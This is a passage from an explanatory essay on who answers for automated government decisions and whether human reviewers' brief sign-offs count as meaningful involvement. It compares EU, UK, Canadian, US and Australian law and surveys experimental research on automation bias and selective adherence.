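New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation advises regulators that accountability stays with the legally authorised decision-makers and does not pass to the tool or its vendor. Its *Responsible AI in Action*, in a summary for senior leaders, says they have to provide clear delegations, a known owner for each system, a route for raising problems, and the ability to pause or withdraw the software. Reviewers should understand the software well enough to challenge it, and should be able to "make and defend decisions independently of AI suggestions". This suggests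 testing whether the official can explain, without the score or the draft letter, why Keller can't have her licence.

The advice isn't binding, so Keller could not go to court on the grounds that her reviewer failed that test. The summary also tells leaders to make reviewers question the software's output, but it doesn't mention how much time reviewers should have or what should happen to a reviewer whose override turns out to be wrong.

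### Names on the letter

Several countries require authorities to identify an official to the applicant. In France, the code that governs relations between the public and the administration entitles an applicant to learn the name and position of the official handling her case. It also requires a written decision to carry the name, position and signature of the person who made it. An authority that delivers the decision through an online service can omit the signature if it gives the person's name, position and department. The code allows exceptions where naming an official would endanger public security.

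Germany's federal law on administrative procedure requires a written decision to identify the authority and to carry the signature or name of its head, a deputy or somebody they have authorised. But if the authority issues the decision with the help of automatic equipment, it may leave out both the signature and the name. This exemption dates from the 1970s. Today it means that a rejection can omit the name of any official when the applicant has the most reason to wonder whether anyone looked at her file.

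Naming an official on a rejection notice helps the applicant ask questions and may make the official more careful. But the name is poor evidence of who made the decision, as the notices with McDonald's name show.

Article 14 of Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, allows public bodies to use AI only to support their decisions. The person who decides keeps that power and remains solely responsible for any decision or procedure that involved AI. Public bodies must let people know how the AI works and keep its use traceable. They must also adopt technical, organisational and training measures so that staff can use it responsibly, but within their existing budgets.

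"Solely" may mean only that a person rather than a machine is responsible, which is close to what McMahon told the government's lawyers. It could also mean that the official who signs is responsible, rather than the managers who bought the software. Under that reading, an Italian counterpart of Keller's reviewer would answer alone for a field that a program had misread, with whatever training her employer could afford. The first reading makes more sense, because the article contrasts the person with the technology and nothing in it excuses the official's superiors.

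### The nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system may serve as a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame and so protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A relief valve stuck open, but an indicator in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the indicator showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misjudged what was happening, and much of the early blame fell on them. A reviewer whose screen shows "documents verified" may be in a similar position if the software has checked only that the documents exist.

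Elish's argument is a serious objection to rules that require only a person's name on each decision. When a reviewer misses a system's mistakes, the rejection letters carry her name, not the name of the manager who accepted a system with that error rate. The authority can discipline her and announce that it has dealt with the problem while keeping the software.

But the person nearest to the machine is sometimes the right one to blame. In the humanities case, Fox was the closest to ChatGPT, and he chose the question, accepted the answers and sent the notices. Elish's objection applies to people who have little control over the system, so it is a much better defense of an overworked reviewer than of Fox.

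### Would two names be better?

An authority could respond to Elish by naming a case officer who answers for Keller's rejection and a system owner who answers for the software. The false entry in her file shows why both would be useful. The case officer can correct it and reconsider the application. The system owner can find every other applicant whose surrendered licence the software recorded as withdrawn. A case officer would have no reason to search for them, and probably no access to their files.

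Robodebt is the strongest example in favour of holding a system owner accountable, because one faulty calculation affected hundreds of thousands of Australians. Blaming the staff who handled individual debts would have done little good, since the remedy was to stop averaging income.

The obvious weakness is that the two can blame each other. The case officer can say that the software misled her, and the system owner can say that she was there to catch its mistakes. An authority can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what each must answer for. The case officer would answer for errors she could have found by checking the file carefully in the time she had. The system owner would answer for errors that recur across files, including any that an alert case officer might have caught. Both might be at fault in the same case, since one person's fault does not reduce the other's.

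A system owner can become a crumple zone too. If he is a middle manager with no budget, and the vendor won't let him inspect the software, he takes the blame for the people above him, just as the reviewer did. He needs the power to suspend the software without first having to persuade others that the backlog can wait. He also needs information from the vendor, which is why the Ministry for Regulation advises leaders to write audit rights, monitoring and exit terms into their contracts.

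Requiring two names on a letter would not have stopped DOGE, because people willing to put one misleading name on it can also add a second. Fox and Cavanaugh left a record in emails and spreadsheets, which exposed them. An authority that wants the officials it names to be the people who made the decision therefore has to log who ran the system, what instructions they gave it, and who accepted or changed the result.

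Keller shouldn't have to work out which of the two to pursue, either. The authority rejected her, so it should correct the decision and pay any compensation the law allows. It can then settle with the reviewer, the managers and the vendor which of them was at fault, without keeping her pharmacy closed while they argue.

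## When does the law treat a decision as made by a human?

Suppose a reviewer at Ruth Keller's authority finds forty recommended rejections in his queue at two o'clock. By three he has confirmed all forty, including hers, at an average of 90 seconds each. The manual gives him full power to override the software. According to the system's log, he opened every summary page and looked at attachments in six files.

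Whether the law treats those forty decisions as made by a human depends on the country. Keller's rights may depend on how the law classifies them, because some laws protect people only against automated decisions. The laws differ in what triggers the protection, what the human has to do, whether the human must do it before the rejection or can do it afterwards, and who has to prove that it happened.

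### Article 22 and the token review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a licence has legal effects. But the GDPR protects only human beings, so a company that loses a product approval can't rely on it.

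An authority may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests. A licence isn't a contract, and consent means little when the applicant cannot apply elsewhere, so a public authority will usually need a law that authorises automation. Germany's federal law on administrative procedure lets an authority issue a fully automated decision where a statute permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgement. Software could therefore reject an application for lacking a registered pharmacist, but probably not for lacking "good conduct".

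Most disputes are about the word "solely" in Article 22. In guidelines from 2017, Europe's data-protection authorities rejected the reading that a single click by an official makes a decision human. Under that reading, an authority could avoid Article 22 by employing someone to click. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the guidelines required meaningful involvement, "not a token review". They call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

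The reviewer of the forty files has the authority and may be competent. But he can't have considered all the relevant data in Keller's case if he never opened attachment 14, so her rejection looks automated under the guidelines. Guidelines do not bind courts, though, and the EU's highest court has instead looked at the software's influence on the decision.

### The score that was the decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, identified as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

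If that argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, because it would not have counted as making an automated decision, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The CJEU prevented this outcome in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. The referring German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU held that in those circumstances the score played a "determining role", and that producing it was already an automated decision under Article 22.

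The judges also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. If national law makes an exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision.

The ruling fits the forty rejections well. If reviewers at Keller's authority nearly always confirm a recommended rejection, the recommendation has the same role as OQ's score. But the CJEU case involved two organisations, one of which could avoid responsibility by pointing to the other. Keller's authority runs the software and issues the rejection itself, so a court could confine the ruling to cases where one organisation produces the score and another makes the decision. That would be a strange result, since an authority could then avoid the ruling by doing its scoring in-house.

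A court would also need evidence of how much the reviewers relied on the software. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU accepted the German court's description of such reliance without investigating it. One hour of complete agreement proves little, because all forty recommendations might have been right. Several months of near-total agreement, with attachments left unopened, would be much stronger evidence.

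Later in December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied SCHUFA to a public body. The Austrian employment service had planned to calculate each jobseeker's chances of finding work and use the result to sort jobseekers into groups that received different help. Its counsellors would have the final say, but the court did not accept that this settled the matter. It sent the case back for findings on how far the calculation would determine the counsellors' choices. Keller's authority could expect similar questions about its training and instructions.

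### Uber's drivers

Uber closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. For instance, Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had.

This is the closest match to the forty files, and it puts the burden of proof on the authority, which can meet it more easily because it has the log and the reviewer's training record. Keller has access to neither. The GDPR also requires an organisation that processes personal data to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so an authority that can't show what its reviewer did is in a weak position.

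Uber also received the largest penalty so far under Article 22. Complaints from 171 French drivers led the Dutch data-protection authority to fine the company €824,990,000 in August 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. It told reporters that it had ended the process for suspected fraud in 2021 and the deactivations in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

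The fine gives organisations a strong reason to put a person into the process, but little guidance on how much that person must do. The regulator found that Uber's decisions were fully automated, so it did not have to decide whether a hurried human review would have changed that finding.

Article 22 may change. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. The Commission wanted to replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a list of situations in which organisations may automate them. It also wanted to clarify that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. This would help banks more than licensing authorities, which would still need a law permitting them to automate decisions.

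The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament had yet to adopt its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). Once it does, the institutions have to negotiate a common text. Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment apply in the meantime.

### Britain's new test

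The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) explains that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

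The UK wording resembles that of the European guidelines, but the consequences are quite different. In the EU, an authority that makes a solely automated decision breaks the law unless an exception applies. In the UK, it may usually make such a decision if it tells the person about it and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the outcome. Stricter rules apply to decisions involving sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026).

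A human can therefore become involved after the rejection, and only for people who object. If thirty of the forty applicants never reply, no one will look at their attachments. The same would be true in the appeal-based system that Aziz Huq's argument would allow.

A British authority could give its reviewer enough time for real involvement, or admit that the software decides and offer the safeguards against automated decisions. Keller would be worst off if it did neither and insisted that the reviewer's 90 seconds were meaningful, because it would then not have to offer her those safeguards. She would still have whatever appeal the licensing law provides.

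The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* makes that position hard to defend. It treats decisions as solely automated when they do not reflect real human control over the result, and it does not accept a "rubber stamp" as meaningful involvement. In 2019 the ICO had already advised that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation, and should not "routinely" apply it. A reviewer who confirms forty recommendations in a row may have weighed up each one, but the authority would need more evidence than his signature to show it.

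The latest guidance is still a draft. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) opened a consultation on 31 March 2026, which is also meant to inform a statutory code of practice on AI. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. According to Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*, the draft defines "decision" broadly, which should make it harder to dismiss a score as only preparation for a decision. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which suggests they need the guidance.

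Ministers could override much of this. The Act lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that define whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular cases. A minister could use this power to make a trained official's confirmation sufficient in order to clear a backlog, or to require the official to read the whole file after a scandal.

The same Act contains two other versions of the test. The version for police and other law-enforcement bodies covers only decisions with an adverse effect, so unlike the general version, it treats rejections differently from approvals. These bodies can also skip the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

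Under the rules for the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The reviewer had forty such opportunities in an hour, so his decisions would not count as entirely automated even if he had clicked through them without looking at the cases.

### The EU's AI Act

Articles 14, 26 and 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems, usually regardless of whether a human made the final decision. An official's signature on the letter does not in itself take a system out of that category. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and helping authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. Ordinary business licences and building permits are not on the list, so Keller's pharmacy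 would probably not be covered, though an applicant for housing benefit would be.

Article 14 concerns how the developer designs the system. The people who oversee it must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse the output in a particular case. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. A screen that shows only the word "reject" would make that difficult.

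Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A lawyer for the forty applicants could argue that support includes time, and that nobody can oversee a system at 90 seconds a file. However, the Act sets no minimum time, and the authority would reply that it supplied training, a manual and an override button. Article 26 also requires the authority to tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

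Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person demand a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the system's output, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in her view, harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. To get the explanation the CJEU upheld in the Dun & Bradstreet case, she would have to prove that the decision was solely automated. Article 86 doesn't require this, so a human reviewer's sign-off wouldn't defeat her request. However, Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already gives her the same right.

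None of the oversight duties apply to these uses yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in its simplification package. The EU adopted the AI part of that package on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026). The new dates, given in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits and visas, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The Act's original transition rules gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

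The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, so an applicant could argue that it has applied since August 2026. The authority could answer that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk have not taken effect, so Article 86 does not yet cover any system.

### Canada's levels and Canada's courts

Canada's federal government has a more detailed rule, the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them, so it applies even when a system only recommends a rejection. The department first completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels.

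| Level | Likely impact of the decision | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **I** | Little or none, easily reversible and brief | Software may decide alone |
| **II** | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | Software may decide alone |
| **III** | High, hard to reverse and continuing | A human makes the final decision |
| **IV** | Very high, irreversible and permanent | A human makes the final decision |

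At the higher levels, a department that denies someone a benefit or service, or takes regulatory action against them, must give them a meaningful explanation with the decision. The explanation should cover the system's role, what it produced and the main factors that led to the outcome. The department must also justify the decision itself, which requires more than listing the factors that influenced it.

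Whether the Directive requires a human decision depends on the level, and departments complete the questionnaire that sets it themselves. IRCC rated the effects of its visa triage as at most moderate and reversible, which matched level II, where the Directive does not require a human decision. If Keller needed a federal licence, her authority would have an incentive to describe the loss of a pharmacy as a temporary setback.

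If the department chose level III, the reviewer would have to make the final decision, and formally he did so forty times. The Directive also requires human intervention at earlier points in the process, but it doesn't set a minimum for how carefully anyone must read. The Directive is government policy, with consequences mainly for departments and their staff, so an applicant can't simply sue because the department broke it.

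Canadian judges have applied ordinary administrative law to the issue. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that AI had shaped the refusal through Chinook, a spreadsheet program. Justice Henry Brown found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision, and held that the use of AI did not determine whether the decision was reasonable. Karas and Asadi note that the applicant has to connect the tool to a specific error.

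Karas (2026) observes in *AI and accountability* that applicants often cannot get the information they would need to do that. Canadian courts also presume that an official considered all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise. In Amsterdam, by contrast, Uber lost because it could not show what its employees had done.

A Canadian court might still help Keller. In *Mehrara* (2024), an officer refused a study permit because he doubted that the applicant's career plan made sense. The applicant had explained in detail how the course related to her education, work experience and business plans. Justice Michael Battista set the refusal aside because the officer did not address that evidence in his reasons. Battista did not find that Chinook had caused the mistake or restricted the officer's discretion.

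If Keller challenged her rejection in the same way, she would show the judge attachment 14 and point out that the authority's letter never mentions it. She would not mention the 90 seconds the reviewer spent on her file, and her argument could succeed even if the review had taken an hour. The same argument would not help an applicant whose rejection letter reads well because a language model wrote it and covered every attachment.

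### Washington's memorandum

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It imposes minimum practices on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. The software behind the forty rejections would qualify. Having a human reviewer doesn't exempt the agency, because a recommendation can be a principal basis for a decision that someone else signs.

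Agencies must test such systems before use, assess and monitor their impact, train the staff who work with them, and provide human oversight, fail-safes and a consistent way to appeal. These duties mostly concern the system, so an inspector would check whether the agency had trained the reviewer but might never look at what he did with Keller's file. People can be involved before the decision, through oversight, and afterwards, through an appeal.

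Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, stop using the systems or obtain a waiver. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results at 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its practices for 90 high-impact uses already in operation, and withdrew or retired four others. NASA told reporters that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed monitoring as unfinished and an independent review as not done. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses.

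Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying their systems. The Department of Energy reclassified two Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records system. These changes may well have been correct, since filing records seldom involves rejecting anyone. But the agency that must meet the requirements also decides whether they apply, just as Canadian departments rate their own systems.

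The most worrying gaps are at departments that decide large numbers of applications. Homeland Security, which handles immigration benefits, and Health and Human Services, which includes Medicare's administrators and the Food and Drug Administration, had neither replied to FedScoop nor published updated inventories. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, although agencies had known about the deadline for a year. The lack of a reply or an updated inventory doesn't prove that either department failed to comply, but people whose applications were rejected couldn't check whether it had.

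The memorandum is an instruction to agencies, so an applicant has little chance of enforcing it in court. An American in Keller's position would have a better chance relying on the duty to give reasons.

### Australia's unfinished framework

After Robodebt, the royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services. The Australian government accepted the idea, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on it from November 2024 to January 2025. No general statute appears to have followed. Applicants still depend on the law governing each scheme and on rulings such as *Pintarich*, which requires a mental process for a decision.

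The reviewer would satisfy that requirement with very little effort. He read the word "reject", chose to go along with it, and clicked. The test in *Pintarich* distinguishes a letter that somebody thought about from one that nobody did, but it was not designed to measure the quality of that thought.

A narrower rule takes effect on 10 December 2026, when amendments to the Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make. The duty extends to programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making such a decision, so it would cover the forty recommendations despite the reviewer's involvement. An applicant would learn that the authority uses software in cases like hers, but not what the software did in her own case.

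### Ninety seconds under each test

| Rule | What triggers it | What the human has to do | When | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU: GDPR Article 22** | A solely automated decision with serious effects | Consider the case, with power to change the result | Before the decision, unless an exception applies | Mainly the authority |
| **UK: Articles 22A–22D** | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Exercise real control, or intervene when the person objects | Before or after | Mainly the authority |
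| **EU: AI Act** | Use of a listed high-risk system | Understand, question and if necessary override the output | While the system is in use | The developer and the authority |
| **Canada: Directive** | A federal system that makes or supports a decision | Make the final decision at levels III and IV | Before | The department, largely through its own assessment |
| **Canada: courts** | A legal challenge to the decision | Hold the authority and answer the main evidence | Before | The applicant |
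| **US: M-25-21** | Output that is a principal basis for a serious decision | Oversee the system and provide an appeal | Before and after | The agency, in its reports to OMB |

The two data-protection laws provide the most direct route to examining what the reviewer did in those 90 seconds. Canadian judges would examine the reasons he gave and usually take his role for granted. The forty clicks could count as human decisions under both Canada's Directive and the British rule for intelligence services. An American inspector would probably concentrate on the agency's procedures. The AI Act could require better conditions for the reviewer from December 2027, but a breach would not in itself make his decisions automated.

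Formal tests have some advantages. An authority can tell in advance whether it complies, and judges don't have to question an official about what he was thinking, which American courts have avoided since the *Morgan* litigation. The time spent on a file is also a crude measure of how much thought it received. If all forty applicants had left the registered pharmacist's name blank, 90 seconds would be plenty to confirm each rejection. It is far too short to decide whether Keller was to blame for a withdrawn licence, let alone to discover that no regulator withdrew it. To decide whether the reviewer's involvement was meaningful, a judge has to know what was in the files.

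Authorities may also adapt to a test of substance in ways that do not help applicants. A manager who worries that the reviewer has agreed with every recommendation could tell him to override two an hour. His record would then look more like the product of human judgment, but he still would not have opened Keller's attachment.

The best evidence about her case is the log, which she has probably never heard of. A data-protection regulator can demand it, and a court may order the authority to produce it. When Article 26 of the AI Act takes effect, authorities that use a listed system will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If an applicant spends seven months on an internal appeal before she finds a lawyer, the authority may already have lawfully deleted the record of those 90 seconds.

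## Do human reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

Ruth Keller's reviewer confirmed forty rejections between two and three o'clock, and at least one of them, hers, was wrong. Researchers have studied how often reviewers notice such mistakes in experiments and, less often, in working government offices.

### How an error survives

The reviewer sees the score and the word "reject" before any evidence. People's judgements tend to stay close to a figure they have already seen, even when they know it is arbitrary, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and had them roll dice to set the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice, and people who rolled a high number proposed a sentence of about eight months on average, compared with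 about five for those who rolled a low one. A score of 34% deserves more weight than a roll of the dice, but the reviewer still can't tell how much of his agreement comes from the number rather than the file.

He then looks for a ground for rejection. The draft letter mentions a withdrawn licence, so he checks the electronic form, which lists one too. The match reassures him, but both entries come from the same misread phrase. A reviewer with 90 seconds will probably stop at the first ground that seems to hold up, and the software has already supplied it. In some offices he couldn't easily check further, because his screen shows only a summary or a spreadsheet row and the original documents are kept elsewhere.

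He may also have to defend an override, which makes agreement the easier choice whenever he is in doubt. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites earlier research in which people relied less blindly on automated advice when they were accountable to others for the result, and more blindly when the task was complex or time was short. The reviewer might therefore check more carefully if he had to defend every decision, not only his overrides.

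### Following too much, or following when it suits

Automation bias, or following a system's output without adequate checking, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on wrong advice despite available evidence against it. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the software did not flag it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both in a simulated flight task in 1999. Volunteers with a reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events it failed to announce, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Volunteers without the aid did better at monitoring. Keller suffered an error of commission. Errors of omission are more likely to produce wrong approvals.

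Selective adherence means following a recommendation more readily when it fits what the reviewer already believes. A reviewer who distrusts pharmacists with foreign degrees might immediately accept a recommendation to reject one, but read the whole file when the software recommends rejecting a local graduate.

The two biases can produce the same number of mistakes. Suppose that in each of two offices, software wrongly recommends rejecting 100 pharmacists, 50 trained abroad and 50 at home. In the first office, reviewers miss 30 errors in each group. In the second, they miss 45 among the foreign-trained pharmacists and 15 among the others. Both offices issue 60 wrong rejections, so an audit that counted only the total would show no difference between them. But reviewers in the second office are three times as likely to miss an error when the applicant trained abroad.

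People can also err in the opposite direction by disregarding a system's advice even when following it would lead to better decisions. This tendency, called algorithm aversion, often appears after they see the system make a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault in a cockpit, where a person could in principle know the correct answer. Researchers have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Reviewing Keller's file involves both kinds of task. Her reviewer might distrust the forecast that she has a 34% chance of a serious breach but still believe the false entry about her licence, which he could have checked.

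### Defendants, teachers and police officers

Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested how people use a risk score in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or face a new arrest if released before trial. Only some participants saw a risk assessment's prediction, and those who did could not reliably judge its accuracy or their own. This suggests that reviewers may struggle to spot a bad score, since they would have to know when to distrust it.

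Participants also used the score differently depending on the defendant's race. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) reports that they were more likely to predict a higher risk for Black defendants when they had the tool's help. The paper notes that earlier work by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had not found race to be a factor in people's predictions, so the evidence from such experiments is mixed. The participants were also online workers rather than judges, with no courtroom, no lawyers to correct them, and no prospect of meeting the defendant again.

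*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands that come closer to public administration. Participants made a decision about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in the first experiment, which had 605 participants, or in the second, which had 904.

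This shows that people did not defer to an algorithm more than to a person, but they may still not have checked its advice properly. If Keller's reviewer would confirm a colleague's recommendation as readily as the software's, he has no particular bias towards automation, but she is still refused her licence. An authority that replaced a careful colleague with an error-prone program would wrongly reject more applications, because its reviewers would trust the program just as much.

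The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Here too, it made little difference whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the human expert.

In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants again showed no special deference to the algorithm, but this time they showed no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show it, because the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.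 If the scandal was the cause, the effect may fade as officials forget it or retire.

In *'Just Like I Thought'* (2023), Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where to send patrols. The officers tended to follow recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. An officer with good intuition would catch some of the system's errors this way, but a prejudiced officer would keep the prejudice and could cite the system's recommendations to support it.

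### Overseeing a system that discriminates

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran one of the largest experiments on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 Italians and Germans to act as applicants. Each did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they received money that tripled, then chose how much to return to the lender. The researchers trained AI models on the results.

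They then asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done the sums or how much money that applicant had returned.

The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. One group of 460 chose without AI. Another 474 received grades from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 received grades from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The professionals with AI knew which kind they had, and the researchers warned the third group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

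The warning made little difference, since the professionals were about as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Still, the AI changed who the professionals chose. Without it, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the gender difference disappeared, but they still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

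The Commission's own summaries emphasise different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's policy innovation team, reported that overseers had largely ignored the AI's advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone was not enough to prevent discrimination. Both can be true, because a weak influence that always pushes in the same direction may go unnoticed in any one choice, but it adds up over thousands. An overseer can therefore disagree with a system often and still pass on its bias.

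Gaudeul and colleagues describe their participants as averse to algorithms rather than biased towards automation. They also conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences, which would be selective adherence. Their measurements support the narrower claim that the professionals brought their own biases to the task and the AI did not strengthen them. The professionals' preferences affected their choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI.

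The experiment is an imperfect test of whether people catch wrong recommendations, because following the generic AI's discriminatory advice was unfair but may well have made participants money. Most participants would have earned more by always following either AI than they did by making their own choices. In interviews afterwards, the 13 participants who volunteered saw themselves as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer advice on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. Officials who reject applications often lack that feedback too.

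### Advice from a language model

A language model gives the reviewer an argument as well as an answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects experts. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors then diagnosed six written cases, and all could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

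Doctors given correct AI recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. They could ignore the recommendations and look things up elsewhere, but neither this freedom nor their training fully protected them from the flawed advice. Some of the gap probably reflects how much the correct advice helped the first group. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much the flawed advice lowered doctors' scores compared with working alone.

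In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work. People with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while people with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey relied on self-reports from memory and did not measure how many errors people caught.

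These newer studies extend the older results to systems that generate text, but neither tested officials deciding real applications. The doctors used GPT-4o, which many models have since surpassed. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but reviewers might not get better at finding the ones that remain. A reviewer who finds an error in one file out of ten has a reason to keep looking, but if only one in a thousand is wrong, he may go weeks without finding any and will probably look less carefully when one arrives.

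### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

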